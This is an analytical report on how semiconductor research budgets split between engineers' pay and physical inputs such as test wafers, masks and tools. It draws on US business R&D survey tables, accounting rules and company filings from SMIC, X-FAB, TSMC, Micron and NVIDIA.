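# How chip research budgets divide between engineers and wafers, masks and tools

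## What a chip research budget buys

Semiconductor research and development means inventing new chips and new ways to make them. US chip companies spent about $50 billion on it in 2021, according to *American Semiconductor Research*, a 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association (a US trade body) and Boston Consulting Group. Part of such a budget pays people, and much of the rest buys what they need to test their ideas: silicon wafers (the thin discs on which manufacturers build chips), photomasks (the patterned plates they use to print each layer), fabrication machines, clean buildings and computers.

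The split between engineers' pay and spending on wafers, masks and tools limits how much a company could save if software did the engineers' thinking. If pay made up half the budget, free engineering could at most halve it. The company would still have to wait for wafers, which take the same time to pass through a factory whether a person or a program planned the work.

### Three kinds of research, and who does them

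Chip design determines what a chip does and where each transistor and wire goes. Process development works out the manufacturing steps, and the settings for each, that turn that design into a working chip. Equipment development produces the machines that chip factories, called fabs, buy to carry out those steps.

Some firms do only one kind of chip research. Fabless firms such as Qualcomm, AMD, Apple and NVIDIA design chips and pay others to make them; the Semiconductor Industry Association put their share of private-sector research at about 55%. Foundries such as TSMC and GlobalFoundries make chips to other firms' designs, so their research goes mainly into manufacturing processes. Integrated manufacturers, including Intel, Micron, Samsung and Texas Instruments, design and make their own chips. ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron develop chipmaking machines. Some firms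 fit more than one group (Intel and Samsung also run foundries), but a single average for the chip industry would still be misleading, because it would combine firms that own no fabs with firms whose assets are mostly fabs.

NVIDIA and Micron, a memory maker, give different reasons for changes in their spending. NVIDIA's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for the year to January 2026 puts research at 8.6% of revenue, or roughly $18.6 billion. Operating expenses, most of which were research, rose 41% that year, and the company attributes the rise to pay for a larger workforce and to computing and infrastructure, without mentioning wafers. Micron's *2025 10-K* says its $3.8 billion research expense varies mainly with the number of development wafers it processes and products it develops, followed by personnel and then advanced equipment dedicated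 to new products and processes. These explanations are weaker evidence than a breakdown of total spending because they cover only year-to-year changes, in which a large and stable payroll would hardly show up.

Equipment research divides its budget in a third way, because its experiments are whole machines. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that ASML, Intel, Samsung, TSMC and others invested between $10 billion and $17 billion to make it commercially usable, after public research programs had supported the early work. That sum includes both engineers' pay and prototype hardware. When ASML sells a finished machine, the buyer's whole payment counts as equipment spending, including the part that covers ASML's engineers. This shift from labor to equipment doesn't appear in any single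 company's accounts.

### One process experiment

Suppose engineers at a memory company find that the deep, thin holes in a new chip are too narrow at the bottom. They suspect the gas mixture in the etching machine, which carves the holes.

To plan an experiment, a process engineer goes through data from earlier batches, picks three gas mixtures and assigns eight wafers to each. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, so one is left as a spare. The money spent on planning goes to salaries and a little computing, and software could take over this stage more easily than any other.

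Next, technicians release the wafers into the fab. These are test wafers, which the company processes to learn something and will never sell. The engineer has to choose how many steps they go through. A "short loop" covers only the steps that form the hole, which is enough to show its shape, and may take days or a couple of weeks. The engineer can find out whether the memory cells work only from a full run, which continues through hundreds of steps to a finished memory chip and takes months.

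Fabrication comes next, with machines repeatedly depositing films, printing patterns, etching and cleaning. The experiment uses gases, chemicals, electricity and, above all, machine hours. The company pays operators and maintenance staff during this stage, while the engineer who planned the test waits or works on something else. The existing masks can be used because the pattern has not changed. If the engineer had wanted to move the holes, the company would have needed at least one new mask first.

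Measurement destroys some of the wafers. An instrument can measure the width of a hole from above without damaging the wafer, but to see the bottom, a technician may have to cut the wafer and put a slice under an electron microscope. Wafers from a full run go on to electrical testing. Finally, the engineer compares the three groups, allowing for ordinary variation between wafers, and often decides to run another round.

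The cost of learning one thing about a process is the number of rounds multiplied by the cost of each round. Better planning and analysis can reduce the number of rounds, but they do much less to reduce the cost or length of each one.

Companies already risk wasting wafers to get results sooner. Micron typically begins processing wafers before it has finished performance and reliability tests, because manufacturing takes so long. If a test then finds a fault, the wafers already in production may be worth little.

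Where the experiment runs also affects its cost. Some companies use a pilot line, a small fabrication line for research and early trials, while others borrow time on a production line. A pilot line needs a nearly complete set of machines even if it processes few wafers, and it needs constant air filtration and maintenance however little it is used. The expense shuts many researchers out. In 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association described manufacturing with features below 60 nanometres as largely inaccessible to US university researchers and start-ups. It also warned that converting several universities from 200-millimetre to 300-millimetre wafers could use up the entire budget of a planned national research centre. The association was arguing for how to spend public money, and it offered the conversion example as an illustration, not a costed estimate.

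### One chip design

A chip design project first pays architects and product managers to specify what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Logic designers then describe the circuits in code. Verification engineers write tests and run them on simulated versions of the chip, and physical designers use software to place the transistors and route the wires. For a large chip, this work can occupy hundreds of people for more than a year.

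Very little chip design work involves handling silicon, but it still has costs besides pay. Simulations run on large banks of servers, and the company rents design software and licenses ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. Servers count as physical inputs, but a software licence is neither pay nor equipment in the ordinary sense and usually ends up in an unclassified remainder. More automated design might well raise computing costs while lowering payroll.

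The turning point is tape-out, when the team releases the finished design for mask making and fabrication. A mask maker writes the pattern onto a mask set, with one or more plates for each layer the fab prints. A new design needs a new set, which costs millions of dollars for an advanced process, and the fab then takes months to run the first wafers. Designers of smaller chips can share the cost in a multi-project run, which puts several designs on one mask set and one batch of wafers.

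When the first chips come back, engineers mount them on boards, switch them on and look for faults. Fixing a wiring mistake may require new masks only for the wiring layers, while fixing a transistor mistake can require a nearly complete new set. Either way, the team has to wait for the fab again. Design teams spend heavily on simulation because an error caught before tape-out takes some engineering and computing time to fix, while the same error in silicon requires new masks, more wafers and months of waiting. NVIDIA reports that manufacturing lead times for some products have exceeded twelve months. That figure is for supply orders, so it is a poor guide to the wait for a prototype, but it shows how much of the schedule is outside a designer's control.

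The foundry's invoice for prototype wafers covers silicon, machine time and the foundry's own staff, but the fabless customer records it all as a purchase. Some of what appears in the customer's books as spending on physical goods therefore pays another company's wages, as with the EUV machine.

### How the spending reaches the accounts

US accounting rules, quoted in PwC's guide *US GAAP*, require a company to expense research costs when it incurs them, which means subtracting the full amount from that year's profit. These costs include engineers' wages and the test wafers the engineers use up.

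If a tool will be useful beyond one research project, the company capitalises it, which means recording it as an asset and charging its cost gradually over its life. The yearly charge is called depreciation, and depreciation on research tools counts as a research cost. Micron spreads the cost of production equipment over seven years and that of buildings over ten to thirty. If a tool has no use beyond one project, the company expenses its full price at once.

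A hypothetical research group spends $60 million a year on pay and $20 million on wafers and materials. In its first year, it also buys a $70 million tool, which it depreciates evenly over seven years.

| Invented example, $ million | Pay | Wafers and materials | Tool | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, money spent | 60 | 20 | 70 | 40% |
| Year 1, company accounts | 60 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
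| Years 2 to 7, money spent each year | 60 | 20 | 0 | 75% |
| Years 2 to 7, company accounts each year | 60 | 20 | 10 | 67% |

In the year of the purchase, 60% of the money went on physical inputs, but the accounts show 33% because they spread the tool's cost over seven years. Over that whole period, both methods give a labor share of 67%. A group that bought one such tool every year would also eventually report depreciation equal to its purchases. The gap lasts while purchases are growing, as they are in much of the chip industry during an investment boom. If the accountants had judged that the tool had no other future use, the first year's accounts would have shown a labor share of 40%, the same as its share of the money spent that year.

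Micron's accounts show how large the gap between capital spending and depreciation can become. In the year to August 2023, the company spent $7.7 billion on property, plant and equipment and recorded almost exactly that much depreciation. Two years later, it spent $15.9 billion and recorded $8.3 billion in depreciation. These totals cover the whole company, and most of its equipment makes products for sale, so they can't be used to correct its research figure, but they show that the bias can be negligible in one year and large soon afterwards. Subsidies add to the bias because Micron subtracts government grants for equipment from the equipment's recorded value, which lowers later depreciation. It received $2.0 billion in incentives tied to such investment in 2025.

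Statisticians instead follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to measuring research, which counts the full price of research equipment in the year of purchase and excludes depreciation. This method corresponds to the "money spent" rows of the table, where the labor share rises from 40% to 75% although the work doesn't change. A survey that uses this method needs several years of data before its average means much for a single firm.

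International accounting standards require companies to capitalise development spending, including internal costs, once a project meets certain criteria, according to the accounting firm KPMG. A company can then record engineers' pay as an asset and charge it off over later years. The charge resembles depreciation on a machine, but it consists partly of wages from earlier years. Anyone comparing a US firm with one that uses the international rules has to find out how much development spending the second firm capitalised.

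### Tools that research shares with production

Many fabs process test wafers and wafers for sale on the same machines, which can make it hard to say which tools belong to research. When neither use predominates, the OECD advises dividing a machine's cost between the two. It accepts a split based on the number of research staff among the users, the time or floor space set aside for research, or the portion the company already charges to its research budget.

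These bases can produce very different charges. A machine might have $10 million of yearly depreciation. Research wafers might be 10% of the wafers it processes but take up 30% of its hours, because engineers keep changing the settings, and research staff might be half of its users. The research charge would then be $1 million by wafers, $3 million by hours or $5 million by users. If the group in the earlier example owned no tools and borrowed ten such machines, its labor share would be 67%, 55% or 46%, respectively.

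The cost of using a production machine for research depends on what else the machine could have been doing. In a half-empty fab, an extra batch of test wafers costs little more than materials and labor. In a full one, it displaces wafers that the company could have sold, and the loss may far exceed any share of the machine's depreciation. More careful record-keeping would not settle how much of that depreciation belongs to research, because the company pays for the whole machine and would record the same depreciation if research stopped.

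The size of a research budget also depends on when new products pass their tests. Micron counts a new product's costs as research until the product qualifies by passing internal reviews and tests of performance and reliability. After that, it counts them as cost of goods sold. A one-quarter delay in qualification therefore adds three months of wafer processing to the research budget, even though the wafers, machines and recipe may be the same before and after.

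## Official surveys of business research costs

The US government surveys companies every year about how much they spent on research and what they spent it on. For 2022, labor made up about 64% of the research spending reported by makers of semiconductors and other electronic components, and physical inputs made up about 16%. The remaining 20% was reported in categories such as "other", which could include either.

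These figures come from the Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey, which the Census Bureau runs with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the US National Science Foundation. The most recent full edition covers 2023. According to NCSES's *Worldwide, domestic, and foreign R&D paid for by the company and others*, the industry spent $50.1 billion on research in the US that year, up from $49.3 billion in 2022. The line-by-line figures below are for 2022. NCSES has scheduled its next release for 29 October 2026.

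NCSES's 2023 table *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company* has the same cost lines, but it covers only research that somebody other than the performing company paid for. That was $3.4 billion of the industry's $50.1 billion. Labor made up 81% of the $3.4 billion, so treating the table as industry-wide would probably overstate labor's share by a lot. Most of this outside money came from foreign companies in 2021. US design offices working for foreign chipmakers would produce such a pattern, though the survey can't confirm it.

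### Who fills in the form

For 2023, the Census Bureau sampled 46,000 of about 1.16 million for-profit, nonfarm companies with at least ten US employees. The sample always includes the companies known to do the most research. Answering is compulsory, but only 71% of companies responded, so statisticians give their answers extra weight to account for those that didn't. Sampling error in the national total is small, with a standard error that NCSES puts at 0.27% of the estimate. Differences in how companies interpret the questions probably affect the total more.

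In 2023, some companies stopped reporting spending that they had included in earlier years but that did not meet the survey's definition of research. NCSES calls the effect on the 2023 total meaningful and will not revise the earlier figures. The slow growth in the industry's reported research spending between 2022 and 2023 may therefore be partly due to this change in reporting.

Each company gets one industry code, usually that of the business in which it does most of its US research, and all its research counts under that code. Code 3344 covers semiconductors as well as bare circuit boards, capacitors, resistors and connectors. Moris and Rhodes (2024) report in *U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries* that about 660 companies under this code did research in the US in 2021. They add that some of these companies' research has nothing to do with chips, and that companies under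 other codes also do chip research. Apple, for example, designs its own chips but presumably counts as a maker of computers or phones, though outsiders can't check its code because individual answers are confidential.

A publicly traded company starts its survey response from the research expense in its annual accounts, so the accounting rules for wages, test wafers and tools carry over into the survey. The definition of research excludes routine testing, quality control and engineering in the early phase of commercial production. For a chipmaker, this probably leaves out much of the work on raising the proportion of good chips once a process is in production, and the wafers used in that work.

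### Where masks, wafers, software and computing belong

The Census Bureau's *Question By Question Guidance* for the 2024 survey describes twelve types of cost. The figures for research that a company performs itself exclude two of them, payments to research partners and contract research. The shares calculated here therefore leave out money that a chipmaker pays to a consortium or an outside design house.

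Masks, wafers and chip-design software do not appear in the descriptions of the other ten lines, though utilities and purchased computing time do. Where a cost is not named, the table gives the line whose definition seems to fit best.

| Item | Line that fits | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers, gases and chemicals | Materials and supplies | Physical |
| Mask sets | Materials and supplies, or depreciation if the company capitalises them | Physical |
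| Prototype wafers bought from a foundry | Materials and supplies, or other purchased services | Physical or unclassified |
| Fabrication and measurement tools | Depreciation, leases, or expensed equipment for cheap items | Physical |
| Electricity for a research fab | Other | Unclassified |
| Design software and licensed circuit blocks | Royalties and licensing fees, or depreciation if the company capitalises them | Unclassified, or physical by default |
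| A company's own servers | Depreciation | Physical |
| Rented computing time | Other purchased services | Unclassified |

The amounts suggest that companies don't always use the lines this way. Chip companies reported only $208 million under "other purchased services" in 2022, or 0.4% of their research costs. That line is supposed to include rented computing time, and it looks too small to also include many of the prototype wafers that fabless firms buy. The wafers are more likely to be under materials, at $4.7 billion, or "other", at $9.1 billion.

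Design software raises the same difficulty. The industry's $554 million of royalties and licensing fees covers patents and circuit blocks as well as any software, and comes to about $6,000 per research employee on the 2021 headcount. That seems low for an industry whose designers use specialised licensed software all day. Some of the software cost is probably recorded under depreciation or "other".

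The labor and physical lines also include other kinds of costs. The Census Bureau tells companies to report any share of staff gym costs that they charge to research under salaries and benefits. The depreciation line includes amortization, the similar yearly charge for patents that a company has bought for its research.

### The split in 2022

The dollar figures come from NCSES's tables for 2020 and 2022, both titled *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. The three classes follow the definitions above, and small differences in the sums come from rounding.

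| Code 3344, $ million | 2020 | 2022 | Share of 2022 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 22,836 | 25,578 | 51.9% |
| Stock awards | 4,562 | 4,699 | 9.5% |
| Temporary staff | 675 | 1,088 | 2.2% |
| **Labor** | **28,073** | **31,365** | **63.6%** |
| Materials and supplies | 3,656 | 4,688 | 9.5% |
| Depreciation | 3,079 | 2,753 | 5.6% |
| Leases | 275 | 432 | 0.9% |
| Expensed equipment | 274 | 192 | 0.4% |
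| **Physical** | **7,284** | **8,065** | **16.3%** |
| Other | 6,898 | 9,137 | 18.5% |
| Royalties and licensing fees | 445 | 554 | 1.1% |
| Other purchased services | 479 | 208 | 0.4% |
| **Unclassified** | **7,822** | **9,899** | **20.1%** |
| **Total** | **43,181** | **49,330** | **100%** |

The labor share changes little from year to year. It was 65% in 2020, and Moris and Rhodes put it at 66% for 2021. It had fallen slightly by 2022, but the physical share also fell, from 17% to 16%, so the decline doesn't reflect a shift towards wafers and tools. The unclassified share grew by two points, because "other" rose by about two and a half points while other purchased services fell.

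Materials and supplies make up less than a tenth of research costs. That share covers everything laboratories use up, including the wafers, masks, gases and chemicals that companies recorded in this category. Wafers and masks could account for much more of the budget only if companies recorded a large part of that spending under "other".

Stock awards raise the labor share noticeably. They are a real cost to shareholders, but companies don't pay them in cash as they do wages. Leaving them out of both pay and the total lowers the 2022 labor share to about 60%.

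NCSES flags a figure when more than half of it comes from reweighting and estimates for missing survey answers. It flagged none of the figures in the industry's 2022 cost breakdown, though any of them may include some estimation. It did flag the 2020 figure for other purchased services, so the fall in that category from $479 million in 2020 to $208 million in 2022 may not reflect a real change in spending.

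### How far the unclassified fifth could move the answer

If all the unclassified costs were pay, the labor share in 2022 would be 84%. If they were all physical costs, the labor share would stay at 64% and the physical share would be 36%. Excluding them gives roughly 80% labor and 20% physical, but this assumes that they divide in the same proportions as the classified costs, and nothing in the survey supports that.

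The survey instructions make the lower end of the labor range more likely. The Census Bureau tells companies to enter an indirect cost under "other" only when no other line applies, so the pay of administrative staff should go on the salaries line. Its examples of "other" costs are travel, training, journal subscriptions, telecommunications and utilities. Very little of this is pay for research staff, and the electricity for a research fab is a physical input.

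A company whose accounting system records overhead as a single sum may still enter the whole sum under "other", including wages. Some companies may well be doing this, since "other" makes up 18.5% of research costs in the chip industry, compared with 14.7% across all industries. The labor share could therefore be somewhat above 64%, but it could be near 84% only if almost every company ignored the instructions.

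### Counting tool purchases instead of depreciation

All these shares count long-lived tools through depreciation. According to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, companies report the purchase price separately, as capital spending. NCSES also publishes a total that subtracts depreciation and adds this capital spending, so that US figures can be compared with other countries'.

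For code 3344 in 2022, the adjustment replaces $2,753 million of depreciation with $4,981 million of purchases, which raises the total to $51,558 million. Labor's share of the total falls to 61%, the share for physical inputs rises to 20%, and the unclassified share falls to 19%.

The adjustment is less reliable than the main table. NCSES warns that the $4,981 million is mostly the product of gap-filling and reweighting, although Moris and Rhodes give a similar figure, $5.0 billion, for 2021. The category includes land and buildings, but also capitalised software and purchased patents, which are not physical. Machinery and equipment made up 64% of it in 2021.

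Tools that research shares with production are a larger source of uncertainty. Companies in the industry invested $32.0 billion of capital in the US in 2021 and attributed 16% of it to research. The Census Bureau asks them to include depreciation on shared equipment "that can be allocated to R&D" but gives no formula for dividing it. If companies' true research purchases in 2022 had been twice what they reported, labor would have been 55% of the adjusted total and physical inputs 27%.

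Purchases were 1.8 times depreciation in 2022. If they stay at that level, the labor share in the ordinary figures should gradually fall towards the adjusted share, even if nobody changes how research is done.

### Companies that make the machines

Chip-making machinery has its own industry code, 333242, which includes equipment for processing and etching wafers and for packaging chips. The industry's US research cost $5.4 billion in 2022. It spent a smaller share of its research budget on labor than chip companies did, and a larger share on physical inputs.

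| 2022 | Labor | Physical | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other components | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| Chips, with tool purchases in place of depreciation | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Chip-making machinery | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Machinery, with tool purchases in place of depreciation | 55% | 24% | 21% |
| All manufacturing | 61% | 16% | 23% |
| Software publishers | 80% | 5% | 14% |

Materials and supplies make up 12% of machinery companies' research costs and depreciation makes up 7%, both higher shares than in the chip industry. That fits research that often involves building prototype machines with expensive parts. Labor's share was 58% in both 2020 and 2021. Physical inputs are still well under half of the total, so building prototypes doesn't by itself make hardware most of the cost of research, at least as companies record it.

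By these measures, the chip industry looks much like the rest of manufacturing. This is surprising given how much chip factories cost, and is most likely because the chip figure includes many companies that own no factory.

### Research staff and what they cost

Moris and Rhodes count 93,000 research employees in the chip industry in 2021. About 80,000 were researchers, including scientists, engineers and their managers. Another 10,000 were technicians and 4,000 were support staff. These figures add up to 94,000 because of rounding.

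The industry's research labor costs were $31.1 billion, or about $335,000 for each of its 93,000 research employees. That consists of $272,000 in salaries and benefits, $54,000 in stock awards and $9,000 for temporary staff. The survey doesn't count temporary staff as employees, so a stricter figure, without their cost, is $326,000. Both figures are what an employee costs the company, including payroll taxes, and are well above take-home pay.

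Some of the 93,000 worked on research only part of the time. Moris and Rhodes put the full-time equivalent at 88,000, which raises the labor cost to about $354,000 per full-time worker. The same calculation gives about $201,000 per research employee for all manufacturing and about $220,000 for chip-making machinery.

These averages may not hold for later years. According to NCSES, US chip research cost $443,900 per research employee in 2023, including everything from pay to wafers. The 2021 figures work out to $510,000. Spending rose 6% over those two years, while the number of research employees rose 22%. If labor was still 64% of the total in 2023, it cost only about $282,000 per employee. Pay is unlikely to have fallen that much, so part of the drop probably comes from changes in how companies count their research staff or in which companies fall under the industry code.

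The staffing figures can also be used to estimate how much of the labor share is engineers' pay. Researchers were 86% of the industry's research employees. If they cost at least as much on average as technicians and support staff, their pay made up at least 56% of all research costs in 2021, out of a labor share of 66%. The rest of the labor share goes to people whose work is partly physical, such as technicians who run tools and prepare samples, so software that plans experiments would not replace all of them.

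Technicians make up about one in nine of the industry's research employees, compared with more than two in five at machinery companies. Design-only firms need few technicians, which must account for some of the difference. Chipmakers may also count as production workers the operators who handle test wafers on a shared line. Those operators' wages could then be included in the research budget as overhead, or left out entirely.

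### Designers and manufacturers in one figure

Many fabless firms are almost certainly in 3344, although Moris and Rhodes describe these firms without saying which code they fall under. The Semiconductor Industry Association put the research of US chip companies at roughly $50 billion in 2021 and attributed about 55% of private-sector chip research to fabless firms. The survey's figure for the same year, $47.4 billion, could hardly be so close to that total if it excluded them. The location of the research also suggests that they are included. About 51% of the research that the industry paid for itself took place in California, where many design firms are based, and 18% in Oregon and Idaho, where Intel and Micron develop their manufacturing processes.

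A question on technology doesn't separate the two groups either. Companies described half of the industry's 2021 research as nanotechnology, but that label fits both a chip design with features a few nanometres wide and the process used to make the chip.

Some arithmetic shows how much the pooling could hide. Suppose fabless firms do 55% of the research in the survey, as in the association's estimate, and everybody else does 45%. The two labor shares must then average out to the industry's 63.6%:

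0.55 × (fabless labor share) + 0.45 × (other companies' labor share) = 0.636

If the fabless share is 70%, the other companies' share is 56%. If it is 80%, as for software publishers, the other companies' share is 44%. The 80% figure is probably near the upper limit for fabless companies, because software publishers don't pay for masks and prototype wafers. These estimates are rough, partly because the association's 55% covers a somewhat different set of companies. Still, the published 64% could be well above the labor share of a company that develops manufacturing processes, though this survey alone isn't enough to determine by how much.

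### Research outside the United States

The cost shares above cover only research done in the US. In 2023, companies under code 3344 also spent $20.9 billion on research abroad, or 29% of their worldwide total, according to NCSES. They employed 144,000 research staff there, more than in the US, and spent $144,800 per employee. Since that figure includes materials and equipment as well as pay, these employees must cost far less than their US colleagues. Lower wages would reduce the labor share abroad if each engineer used as many wafers and tools as one in the US, but many overseas offices do design work that needs few of either.

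Foreign-owned companies report only on their US operations and anything those operations own. The survey therefore excludes process development by TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, two of the leading chip manufacturers. This skews the figures towards design, where labor is probably a larger part of the cost.

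## What leading chip companies disclose in their accounts

Company accounts show research spending at individual firms, which the US survey groups together, but many give only a total. Two foundries publish a breakdown. In 2025, pay made up 34% of research costs at SMIC, China's largest foundry. At X-FAB, a much smaller European foundry, the share was 67%, calculated from figures in its *Annual Report 2025*.

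| Company | Business | Published on research costs | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Foundry | Nine types of cost | 34%, plus any wages under "testing" |
| X-FAB | Foundry | Six types of cost, grants and other credits | 67% |
| TSMC | Foundry | A total, with pay and depreciation only for a wider group of expenses | Between 24% and 65% |
| Micron | Memory maker | A total and reasons for changes | Unknown |
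| NVIDIA | Fabless | A total and reasons for changes | Unknown |

SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker, spent 6.7 trillion won ($4.4 billion) on research in 2025, up 35% from 4.9 trillion won in 2024. These totals come from a regulatory filing reported in The Korea Times' *SK hynix spends $4.4 bil. on R&D* (2026). The labor share can't be calculated from them, but the company's pay figures give a rough upper limit, discussed below with bonuses.

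### X-FAB: mature processes and a large payroll

X-FAB makes analog chips and sensors for cars, industrial equipment and medical devices. Its processes are old by the standards of the most advanced foundries. One popular process has 180-nanometre features, and the next generation will have 110-nanometre features.

| X-FAB research, $ million | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 gross cost |
|---|---|---|---|
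| Pay | 39.9 | 39.0 | 66.9% |
| Materials | 8.1 | 10.1 | 17.4% |
| Maintenance, software and similar costs | 3.8 | 5.4 | 9.3% |
| Depreciation and amortization | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.5% |
| Facilities | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8% |
| Outside services | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1% |
| **Gross cost** | **55.1** | **58.3** | **100%** |
| Government grants | −4.9 | −6.0 | |
| Other credits | −0.4 | −2.6 | |
| **Reported expense** | **49.8** | **49.7** | |

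X-FAB subtracts grants and other credits from its costs, so dividing pay by the reported expense would raise the labor share to 79%. Gross cost is the better denominator because grants don't change what the research uses. Materials, depreciation and facilities make up 23% of gross cost. The remaining 10% is unclassified because the maintenance line also includes software.

The labor share fell from 72% to 67% in one year, although the payroll hardly changed. Spending on materials rose by a quarter, and spending on maintenance and software rose by more than 40%. Reported expense stayed flat because grants and other credits rose too, so it did not show the shift towards physical inputs. With a budget this small, a few extra batches of test wafers could account for much of the change.

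X-FAB charged only $1.8 million of its $113.3 million of depreciation to research, or 1.6%, which looks low for a company that owns six fabs. (The table's figure is higher because it includes amortization.) If research used 5% of the company's machines and buildings, a share assumed here for illustration, research depreciation would be $5.7 million and the labor share would be 63%. Even a threefold error in this charge would therefore change the labor share by only about four points.

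Two kinds of experimental work are missing from the table. X-FAB counts improvements to processes already in production as cost of sales, which is the cost of making what it sells. It probably does the same with the cost of engineering services and prototypes for customers, which brought in $83 million in 2025, more than its whole research expense. These customers are mostly fabless firms, and some of them presumably count what they pay X-FAB as their own research spending. Their research budgets would then cover the wages of some X-FAB engineers, but those wages would appear as purchases.

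### SMIC: a large bill for testing

SMIC spent 5.5 billion yuan on research in 2025, about $780 million at the year-end exchange rate. It spent more of this on what it calls "research testing" than on pay or anything else.

| SMIC research, million yuan | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research testing | 1,597 | 1,971 | 35.7% |
| Pay | 1,644 | 1,818 | 32.9% |
| Share awards | 91 | 47 | 0.9% |
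| Depreciation and amortization | 873 | 788 | 14.3% |
| Repairs and maintenance | 467 | 448 | 8.1% |
| Materials and low-value items | 193 | 242 | 4.4% |
| Fuel, power and water | 73 | 72 | 1.3% |
| Software fees | 417 | 94 | 1.7% |
| Other | 92 | 39 | 0.7% |
| **Total** | **5,447** | **5,519** | **100%** |

Pay and share awards make up 34% of the budget. Depreciation, repairs, materials and utilities make up 28%, and software and other costs about 2%. The split between labor and physical inputs then depends on how much of the remaining 36%, for testing, is physical. If all of it is, physical inputs take up 64% of the budget, nearly twice as much as labor.

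Most of SMIC's testing costs probably come from running test wafers through its fabs, including machine time and perhaps masks. SMIC charges only 3% of its depreciation and amortization directly to research, which would make sense if it counted the cost of using production machines for research under testing instead. Testing costs may also include outside laboratories and the wages of operators who process the wafers.

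X-FAB's production costs give a rough idea of how large those wages could be. Pay makes up about 34% of its cost of sales before grants, inventory changes and other items. If pay made up the same share of SMIC's testing costs, another 12% of SMIC's research budget would be labor, for a total of 46%. The true addition is probably smaller, because SMIC relies much more on expensive machines. Its depreciation on fixed assets equals about half its cost of sales, compared with about a sixth at X-FAB. A labor share between 34% and 46% therefore seems reasonable, and the extra wages would go to people who run machines rather than those who plan experiments.

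The labor share of SMIC's research spending rose slightly from 32% in 2024, but it would have stayed at 32% if software fees hadn't fallen by 323 million yuan. The rise therefore doesn't mean that SMIC's research became more dependent on engineers.

These figures count the cost of tools as depreciation, but SMIC spent 60.0 billion yuan on plant, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2025, 2.2 times its depreciation and amortization. If its purchases for research exceeded research depreciation by the same factor, counting purchases instead would lower the labor share from 34% to 29%. However, most of the new equipment is for production, and research may have received less than its usual share.

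### TSMC: limits instead of a share

TSMC spent NT$246.4 billion on research in 2025. It publishes its total pay and depreciation, but divides them only between cost of revenue and operating expenses, which combine research with selling and administration.

Employees accounted for NT$160.5 billion of operating expenses. If every one of them worked in research, labor would be 65% of the research budget:

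160.5 / 246.4 = 0.65

The lower limit comes from assuming that selling and administration consist entirely of pay. Administration cost NT$82.3 billion. Operating expenses were 9.1% of revenue, or about NT$347 billion, which leaves roughly NT$18 billion for selling. Selling and administration could then account for at most NT$100 billion of the pay, leaving NT$60 billion for research:

(160.5 − 82.3 − 18) / 246.4 ≈ 0.24

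Neither limit is realistic, since administration includes both salaries and other costs. If pay were the same share of research spending as of all operating expenses, that share would be 46%. The calculation for 2024 also gives 46%, but the match is not evidence for or against the assumption.

Depreciation and amortization within TSMC's operating expenses came to NT$44.7 billion, at most 18% of research costs. Even if all of that and all the pay belonged to research, NT$41 billion, or 17% of the research budget, would remain. TSMC must therefore have spent at least that much on research inputs such as materials, test wafers, masks, electricity and outside services. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because some of the pay and depreciation belongs to administration.

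### A manufacturer beside a fabless firm

NVIDIA's filings explain changes in its costs but don't fully break down its research budget, so the comparison with SMIC is limited to what those explanations cover.

| | SMIC, manufacturer | NVIDIA, fabless |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | Year to January 2026 |
| Research expense | $0.78 billion | About $18.6 billion |
| Research as a share of revenue | 8.2% | 8.6% |
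| Pay and stock awards | 34% of research | Part of the total; pay is a stated cause of growth |
| Testing, materials, repairs and utilities | 50% of research | Part of the total |
| Depreciation | 14% of research | Part of the total |
| Software and computing | 2% for software fees | Part of the total; computing is a stated cause of growth |

SMIC and NVIDIA spend almost the same share of revenue on research but use the money differently. SMIC has to test its processes on wafers, while NVIDIA can test most of a design on servers instead.

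A fabless firm probably spends a larger share of its research budget on labor than a manufacturer does. But the reasons NVIDIA gives suggest that its spending on computing is growing quickly, and more automated design could raise that spending further.

Judging by the US survey, American manufacturers probably have a higher labor share than SMIC's 34%. The earlier calculation assumed that fabless firms do 55% of US chip research and that the industry-wide labor share is 64%. If the other companies all had SMIC's labor share, fabless firms would need a share of 88% to produce that average, which is above their likely upper limit of 80%.

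Wages are one likely reason. If SMIC kept the same engineers, machines and test wafers but paid its research staff twice as much, its labor share would rise from 34% to 51%, and the matching figure for US fabless firms would fall to a more plausible 74%. The doubling is only an illustration, but two companies that do the same research in the same way can report very different labor shares because their salaries differ.

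Using X-FAB's 67% creates the opposite problem, because if all non-fabless firms had that labor share, the share at fabless firms would be only 61%, lower than the manufacturers'. X-FAB is probably a poor guide to advanced process development because its research uses older, cheaper processes and it counts much of its experimental work as production. SMIC's research is closer to advanced process development, though it also covers some mature processes, and SMIC's salaries are unlikely to match American ones.

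### Do rising share prices inflate the labor share?

Many chip companies pay engineers partly in shares. When a company's share price doubles, its engineers' existing stock awards double in value, but its research expense doesn't necessarily double.

Under both US and international rules, a company values an ordinary share award on the day of the grant and charges that value to expenses over the period the employee must stay to receive the shares. Later changes in the share price don't alter the charge, but a higher price makes new grants more expensive if the company hands out the same number of shares each year. If it sets grants in dollars instead, it hands out fewer shares at the higher price and the cost stays about the same.

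TSMC has small share schemes for executives. It valued restricted shares at NT$278 each in its March 2023 grant and NT$662 each in its September 2024 grant, so new awards became more expensive. The share price rose 39% between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, but the yearly expense for awards settled in shares was NT$1.2 billion in both years.

Awards that TSMC will pay in cash work differently because the company must revalue them at each reporting date, so a rise in the share price immediately increases the expense. Even so, the expense fell from NT$403 million to NT$304 million, probably because fewer awards were outstanding. All share-based pay was only 0.4% of TSMC's employee costs in 2025, so it could have little effect on the company's labor share.

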